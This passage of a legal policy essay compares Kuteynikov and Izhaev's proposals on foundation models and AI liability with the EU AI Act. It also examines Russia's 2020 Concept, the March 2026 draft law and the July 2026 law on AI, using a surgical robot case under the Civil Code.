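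The Act partly accounts for this. The legal test is a model's capability, and the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the Commission can designate a model that used less computation by decision. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the dataset and the computation used for training. These technical measures may also become outdated, but they are not the only criteria.

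Kuteynikov and Izhaev are therefore right to object to the number, but only partly right to object to the class. A fixed number still has a practical advantage because developers can count their own computation and know in advance which duties to expect. A test based on capability would stay relevant for longer, but developers would be less sure of their duties until the evaluations were done.

### Four requests and the adopted Act

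Kuteynikov and Izhaev end their paper by calling for four measures on foundation models: duties for each company along the chain, a right to refuse the use of one's data in training, access for researchers, and further rules for models under open licences.

The Act goes furthest in assigning duties along the chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into four roles. The developer documents how the model was trained and tested, and passes information to companies that build on it. A "fine-tuner", which trains the model further for a specific purpose, documents mainly its own changes. An "integrator", such as the exam company, builds the model into a product and is the provider of the resulting high-risk system. The deployer, here the school, must follow the instructions, keep a person in control and store the system's logs for at least six months.

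The exam company still doesn't see the training data, but it is now entitled to information about the model. The quality of that information limits how good the company's own checks can be. Teichmann also says it is unclear when an adjusted model becomes a new one, so a start-up that tunes an open model for legal advice may not know whether it has taken on a model developer's full duties. The developer's duties already apply, but the exam company's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

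Kuteynikov and Izhaev want individuals to be able to refuse the use of their data and property in AI training. The Act helps mainly with property. It requires model developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets copyright owners reserve their works from commercial data mining. The Act gives no matching right to people whose customer records end up in a training set, so they have to rely on the GDPR. In 2023 some companies voluntarily offered ways to opt out. Stability AI, which makes image generators, accepted requests from authors to remove their work from its datasets. OpenAI said it would not collect data labelled "Do Not Train", though such a label doesn't affect models already trained on the data.

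The request for researcher access has had the least success. Parliament's draft only allowed testing in sandboxes, but Kuteynikov and Izhaev wanted a legal obligation to give scholars access, so that independent experts could monitor quality and spot threats early. The adopted Act lets the Commission bring in independent experts to evaluate a model, but gives university researchers no general right to examine one. Outsiders often depend on a company's consent and terms.

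METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms can limit what the public learns. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions. The public got an independent opinion but could not check most of the reasons for it. A legal right of access would therefore also need rules on what researchers may publish, which Kuteynikov and Izhaev do not discuss.

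The Act mostly did the opposite of what they requested on open licences. They discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Irene Solaiman to match the openness of a release to the model's level of danger. They take it to mean that developers could not release market-leading models openly at all, because of the risk of leaks and misuse. They also report that a group of companies wanted a clear definition of the "AI components" that open-source rules would cover. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models without systemic risk, and it does not ban the open release of even the most powerful models. Teichmann notes that it is still unclear how open a model must be to qualify for these exemptions.

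He explains the lighter treatment by saying that a developer that has published its model can no longer supervise what others do with it, so responsibility shifts to whoever uses it. That is a fair reason to relax the developer's duties after release, but it is also a reason for stricter duties before release, because the developer cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

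## Can the risk-based model serve as a template for Russia?

Kuteynikov and Izhaev studied the European bill partly with Russia in mind. In 2023 Russia had policy documents on AI but no general statute, and they hoped officials drafting future rules would use their analysis.

They thought Russians should pay attention to the draft Act because it covered providers anywhere in the world if their systems' output was for use in the EU. A Moscow company whose system screened job applications for a Berlin employer would have had to comply. They also expected other governments to follow the EU's example, as had happened with data, antitrust, environmental and food safety rules. Scholars call this influence on other countries' laws the "Brussels effect". Companies hoping to sell in Europe were already adjusting their internal policies to the draft.

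Russia's policy also seemed compatible. The 2020 Concept, the government's policy document on regulating AI and robotics until 2024, declares a risk-based and human-centred approach. Kuteynikov and Izhaev considered most of its key principles similar to the draft Act's. In the same journal issue, Yuri Baturin, who teaches computer law at Moscow State University, lists some of the Concept's ethical standards: human well-being and safety come first, people keep control, and AI must not harm people or manipulate their behaviour.

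These reasons support studying the Act more than copying it. The Moscow company has to follow EU law in Berlin whatever Russian law requires. A matching Russian statute would spare it some duplicate work but would impose the same work on firms that sell only in Russia. Shared principles are also a weak reason to copy the Act, because nearly every government favours safety and human control. The EU turns these principles into duties through lists of uses, technical standards and outside assessors, and Russia would have to create its own.

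### The gap in the 2020 Concept

Kuteynikov and colleagues examined the Concept in 2022. The Concept first names the legal problems that AI raises, then sets tasks for lawmakers, some for all sectors and some for particular fields. They liked this structure but found that the tasks did not match the problems.

One problem the Concept names is that AI systems rely on probabilities and cannot always fully explain their decisions, but none of its general tasks deals with making algorithms transparent or holding anyone accountable for them. The Concept also calls the boundaries of AI regulation unclear but sets no task to define them. Some tasks, such as improving export rules, address none of the problems it names.

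The missing task on transparency matters most because the Concept includes a task on the use of AI in legally significant decisions. Kuteynikov and colleagues argue that the state should not delegate such decisions to AI until it has dealt with opacity. If a program refuses someone a benefit and nobody can explain why, that person can appeal but has no way to show that the decision was wrong.

The Concept includes a task on liability for harm but also states that the technology does not yet call for fundamental changes to liability law. According to Izhaev and Kuteynikov, the government adopted nothing to solve the problem while the Concept was in force. The closest measure was a December 2023 government bill, which dealt only with experimental legal regimes, special regulatory zones where companies can test new technology. It would have required each regime to set conditions for liability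 insurance, including a minimum sum insured. Izhaev and Kuteynikov tried to write a general rule in their 2024 proposal.

### Who pays under the Civil Code

Their subject is harm to third parties, where the victim's claim doesn't rest on a contract. Russian law has no special rule for AI here, so three provisions of the Civil Code do most of the work:

- Article 1064, the general rule, makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, unless they prove that they were not at fault.
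- Article 1079 makes the owner of a "source of increased danger" pay regardless of fault. Vehicles, explosives and high-voltage electricity are typical examples.
- Article 1096 makes the seller or manufacturer of a defective product pay, whichever of them the victim chooses. Liability is again strict, and under consumer law it applies even if the science of the time could not have revealed the danger.

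Some Russian scholars would apply Article 1079 to AI. V. A. Laptev argues that AI systems are sources of increased danger and that their owners should be liable as a general rule. Kharitonova and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2022. N. N. Apostolova would apply the article where nobody intended the harm. Others would first rewrite the criteria for a source of increased danger to account for AI in public places.

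The courts already have some freedom to do this. In 2010 the Supreme Court explained that an activity can qualify if it makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it, a description that fits self-learning machines rather well.

Izhaev and Kuteynikov partly agree that clearer criteria would help, but they reject a blanket rule because AI systems range from robot vacuum cleaners to autonomous military drones, and many could hardly do serious harm. They also object to making owners pay. Owners do not control how safe a system is, because that depends much more on its developers. Strict liability is meant to encourage care, but it cannot do that for people who have no control over safety. It would also put people off buying AI, which would hurt the industry.

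The first objection is overstated, and the second depends on it. A hospital does not design its surgical robot, but it chooses the operations, trains the staff and arranges the maintenance. Car owners do not design their brakes either, yet Article 1079 makes them liable. The third objection is incomplete because developers who become liable will charge more to cover the cost, so buyers will still pay for accidents indirectly.

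A better argument for moving liability to developers is that a developer can learn from failures in every hospital that uses its robot and correct them all with one update, while a single hospital may see only one accident.

### Strict liability for developers

Izhaev and Kuteynikov propose using an AI system's risk level to decide who pays. They sort systems into three groups by the danger they pose to human rights and freedoms.

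The developer of a prohibited system would be strictly liable for any harm it causes, on top of whatever penalty the law sets for developing it. The developer of a high-risk system would also be strictly liable, because people need stronger protection from systems that can seriously affect their rights. Fault-based liability would apply to all other systems.

Foundation models and general-purpose systems would normally count as low-risk. If someone fine-tunes a model and uses it in a high-risk product, the model becomes high-risk too. Strict liability could then fall on the model's developer or on someone else, such as the company that fine-tuned it, depending on the circumstances.

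An invented case shows what would change. A model company trains a large general model. A robotics firm fine-tunes it on recordings of operations and builds it into a surgical robot, which a hospital buys. During an operation the robot cuts an artery, and the patient loses 3 million roubles in earnings and medical costs. (Assume that no contract affects the claim.)

Under present law, the patient's best chance of compensation is under Article 1079. Izhaev and Kuteynikov think robot surgeons may qualify as sources of increased danger. If the court agrees, the hospital pays the 3 million even if its staff did everything right.

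If the patient can prove a defect, the robotics firm is liable under Article 1096. A claim against the model company would be less certain, because the article covers goods, works and services, and the 2020 Concept still left lawmakers to decide how to classify AI under those headings.

If neither article applies, the patient has to rely on Article 1064. The hospital and the robotics firm can each avoid paying by proving that it was not at fault, so the patient may get nothing if both were careful.

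If Russia classified surgical robots as high-risk, the proposal would spare the patient from having to prove a defect or argue about increased danger. This is the proposal's main advantage over present law, because a self-learning system can injure someone without experts ever finding what was wrong with it. The patient would claim from a developer, and the hospital would no longer be strictly liable.

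That may be worse for some patients, because the hospital is easy to find and probably has money or insurance, whereas the robotics firm may be abroad or bankrupt. Izhaev and Kuteynikov also don't explain what happens if the hospital contributed to the accident, for example by skipping maintenance. They don't say whether developers would have the same defence as manufacturers, who can escape liability under existing law by proving that the consumer broke the rules for using the product.

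### Which developer, and which risk level?

The patient still has to know which developer to sue. The robotics firm seems responsible if the robot learned its mistake from the recordings of operations, and the model company if the mistake came from the original training. Experts may be unable to tell where the mistake came from, and the patient would then face the same search for the right defendant that Izhaev and Kuteynikov describe as a problem in current law.

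Lawmakers could solve this by letting the patient claim the full 3 million from either company and leaving the two to divide the cost. But the model company could reasonably object that, as Izhaev and Kuteynikov themselves write, even developers find it hard to predict all the uses of a foundation model. If it is wrong to charge a hospital for a design it cannot control, it is also doubtful whether a model company should pay for a robot it did not know about.

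The rule also needs a Russian classification of AI systems. Izhaev and Kuteynikov say that it could take account of a system's autonomy and field of use, but they leave the details to a separate study. Without a list or test in the law, a court would have to choose the risk level after an accident, and developers would have no more warning than owners have under Article 1079. A fixed list would give them warning, but it would reintroduce the inflexibility that Kuteynikov and Izhaev criticised in the EU model.

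Russia would need more than the EU's list of high-risk systems to assign liability, because the EU wrote the list to decide which systems need checks before release. Exam-grading software is on the list, so its developer would be strictly liable for a wrong grade, even though the student's financial loss is hard to measure. A general chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine would normally be low-risk, so its developer would be liable only if at fault.

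The chatbot example also shows a weakness in the reasoning about low-risk systems. Izhaev and Kuteynikov expect these systems to be technically simpler and less autonomous, making it easier for a victim to work out who did what. That is plausible for a vacuum cleaner, but the proposal puts foundation models in the same group, and they are among the most complex AI systems.

Their account of fault is also inconsistent. They first point out that Russian law presumes the defendant's fault, which makes a victim's claim relatively easy, but their summary of the rule requires proof of fault for low-risk systems. If people injured by low-risk AI had to provide that proof, they would be worse off than they are under Article 1064. The presumption fits the rest of the argument better, and a statute would have to state it clearly.

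### The draft law of March 2026

In early 2026 the Russian government seemed to be moving towards risk-based regulation. Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026) reported that restrictions would mainly apply in areas where AI mistakes are especially dangerous to citizens, such as health care, education and the courts. Other businesses would face no new requirements for now.

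On 18 March the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law on the fundamentals of regulating AI. The law firm KKMP, in a briefing of 20 March 2026, lists seven principles in it, including a risk-based approach. Several provisions resembled those of the EU Act. The draft required that users know they were dealing with AI, and that services label generated content in a form both people and machines could read. It also required system operators to provide a safety manual stating that manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities was unacceptable. Citizens would have had a right to know when an autonomous decision affected their rights, and to challenge such decisions by public bodies before going to court. That would have filled part of the gap that Kuteynikov and colleagues found in the Concept.

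The draft took the opposite approach to Izhaev and Kuteynikov on liability. Developers, operators, service owners and users would all have been liable for unlawful results in proportion to their fault, whatever the system's risk level. A developer could avoid liability by proving that it had obeyed the law and taken exhaustive measures to prevent the result. An operator would not have been liable for harm caused by hidden defects. An operator that had already compensated the victim could recover the money from the developer only by proving that the harm came entirely from defects that existed at handover and that the operator could not reasonably have found.

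In the surgical case, if the hospital counted as the operator, it could have cited a hidden defect in its defense, and the developer could have cited its precautions. On their own, these rules could have left the patient without compensation. It is unclear how they would have worked alongside the strict liability already in the Civil Code.

The draft's risk-based approach was also weak. In *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Ilya Paschenko (2026) objects that it did not clearly set different rules for different levels of risk. It left the criteria, safety requirements and conformity assessment procedures to later regulations, so companies could not tell from the statute what they would have to do.

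Paschenko, a legal scholar at Kuban State University, wants rules that vary with the danger of the technology, but he would build them in stages. He considers a universal and lasting approach to AI extremely ambitious, and points out that AI agents came into mass use only in 2025. In his account, many Russians long thought that regulation would be premature or would hold the technology back. In the meantime, industry adopted its own ethics code, and in 2025 the Bank of Russia sent financial firms a separate one. Paschenko therefore disagrees with Kuteynikov and Izhaev mostly about order and pace. They want a general classification that can support many other rules, while he would first ask which form of AI a rule is for.

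### The law of July 2026

The July law grew out of the March draft, but lawmakers changed its name and most of its substance. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, lists both texts in one timeline. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, received the bill on 25 June as No. 1271570-8, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies", and it became Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the text appeared on the official legal portal the same day. Most of the law took effect on 1 September, and some important parts will follow on 1 March 2027.

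The drafters removed the liability rules before the bill reached the Duma. On 22 June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that they had left responsibility for AI results to later regulations and dropped compulsory labelling. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo, reports that the presidential council on civil legislation had criticised the original draft, partly because some provisions contradicted the Civil Code.

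The adopted law does not sort AI by risk. It covers only "large foundation models", which must have at least a billion parameters, suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. It creates two special categories within that group, "sovereign" and "national" models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), both need a developer under Russian control and data centres in Russia. Both must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A national model may use foreign open-source components, but the developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training.

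Developers of these models can get state support, and the government may allow only their models in certain sensitive areas. In return, they must keep the model secure, set rules for operating it and maintain technical documents. Other developers of large models do not have these duties. The strictest requirements therefore depend on whether a company seeks a special status, so the developer of a dangerous model can avoid them by not applying.

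The Gaidar Institute's legal monitor for July 2026 gives two examples of AI systems that are too small and specialised for the law to cover. A bank may use one to assess borrowers, and a factory may use one to find faulty products. Mistakes could cost people money or put unsafe goods on sale. In the EU, an AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is generally high-risk.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev wanted rules for foundation models as well as risk levels for the products built on them. Russia has adopted a limited version of the foundation model rules but no risk levels. So far, the Brussels effect is visible mainly in the parts of the March draft that were dropped. The Gaidar Institute expects future Russian rules to cover particular sectors, such as finance, trade, industry and transport. Sectoral rules could still use risk levels, but they would not provide the single classification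 that the 2024 liability proposal needs.

The new law changes almost nothing for the patient in the surgical case. The model company may have to keep better documents if its model has national or sovereign status, but the claim for 3 million roubles still depends on Articles 1064, 1079 and 1096 of the Civil Code. Later government regulations could clarify the duties of AI companies, which might help a court decide who was at fault, but they cannot override the Code. Moving strict liability from hospitals to developers would therefore require another statute.
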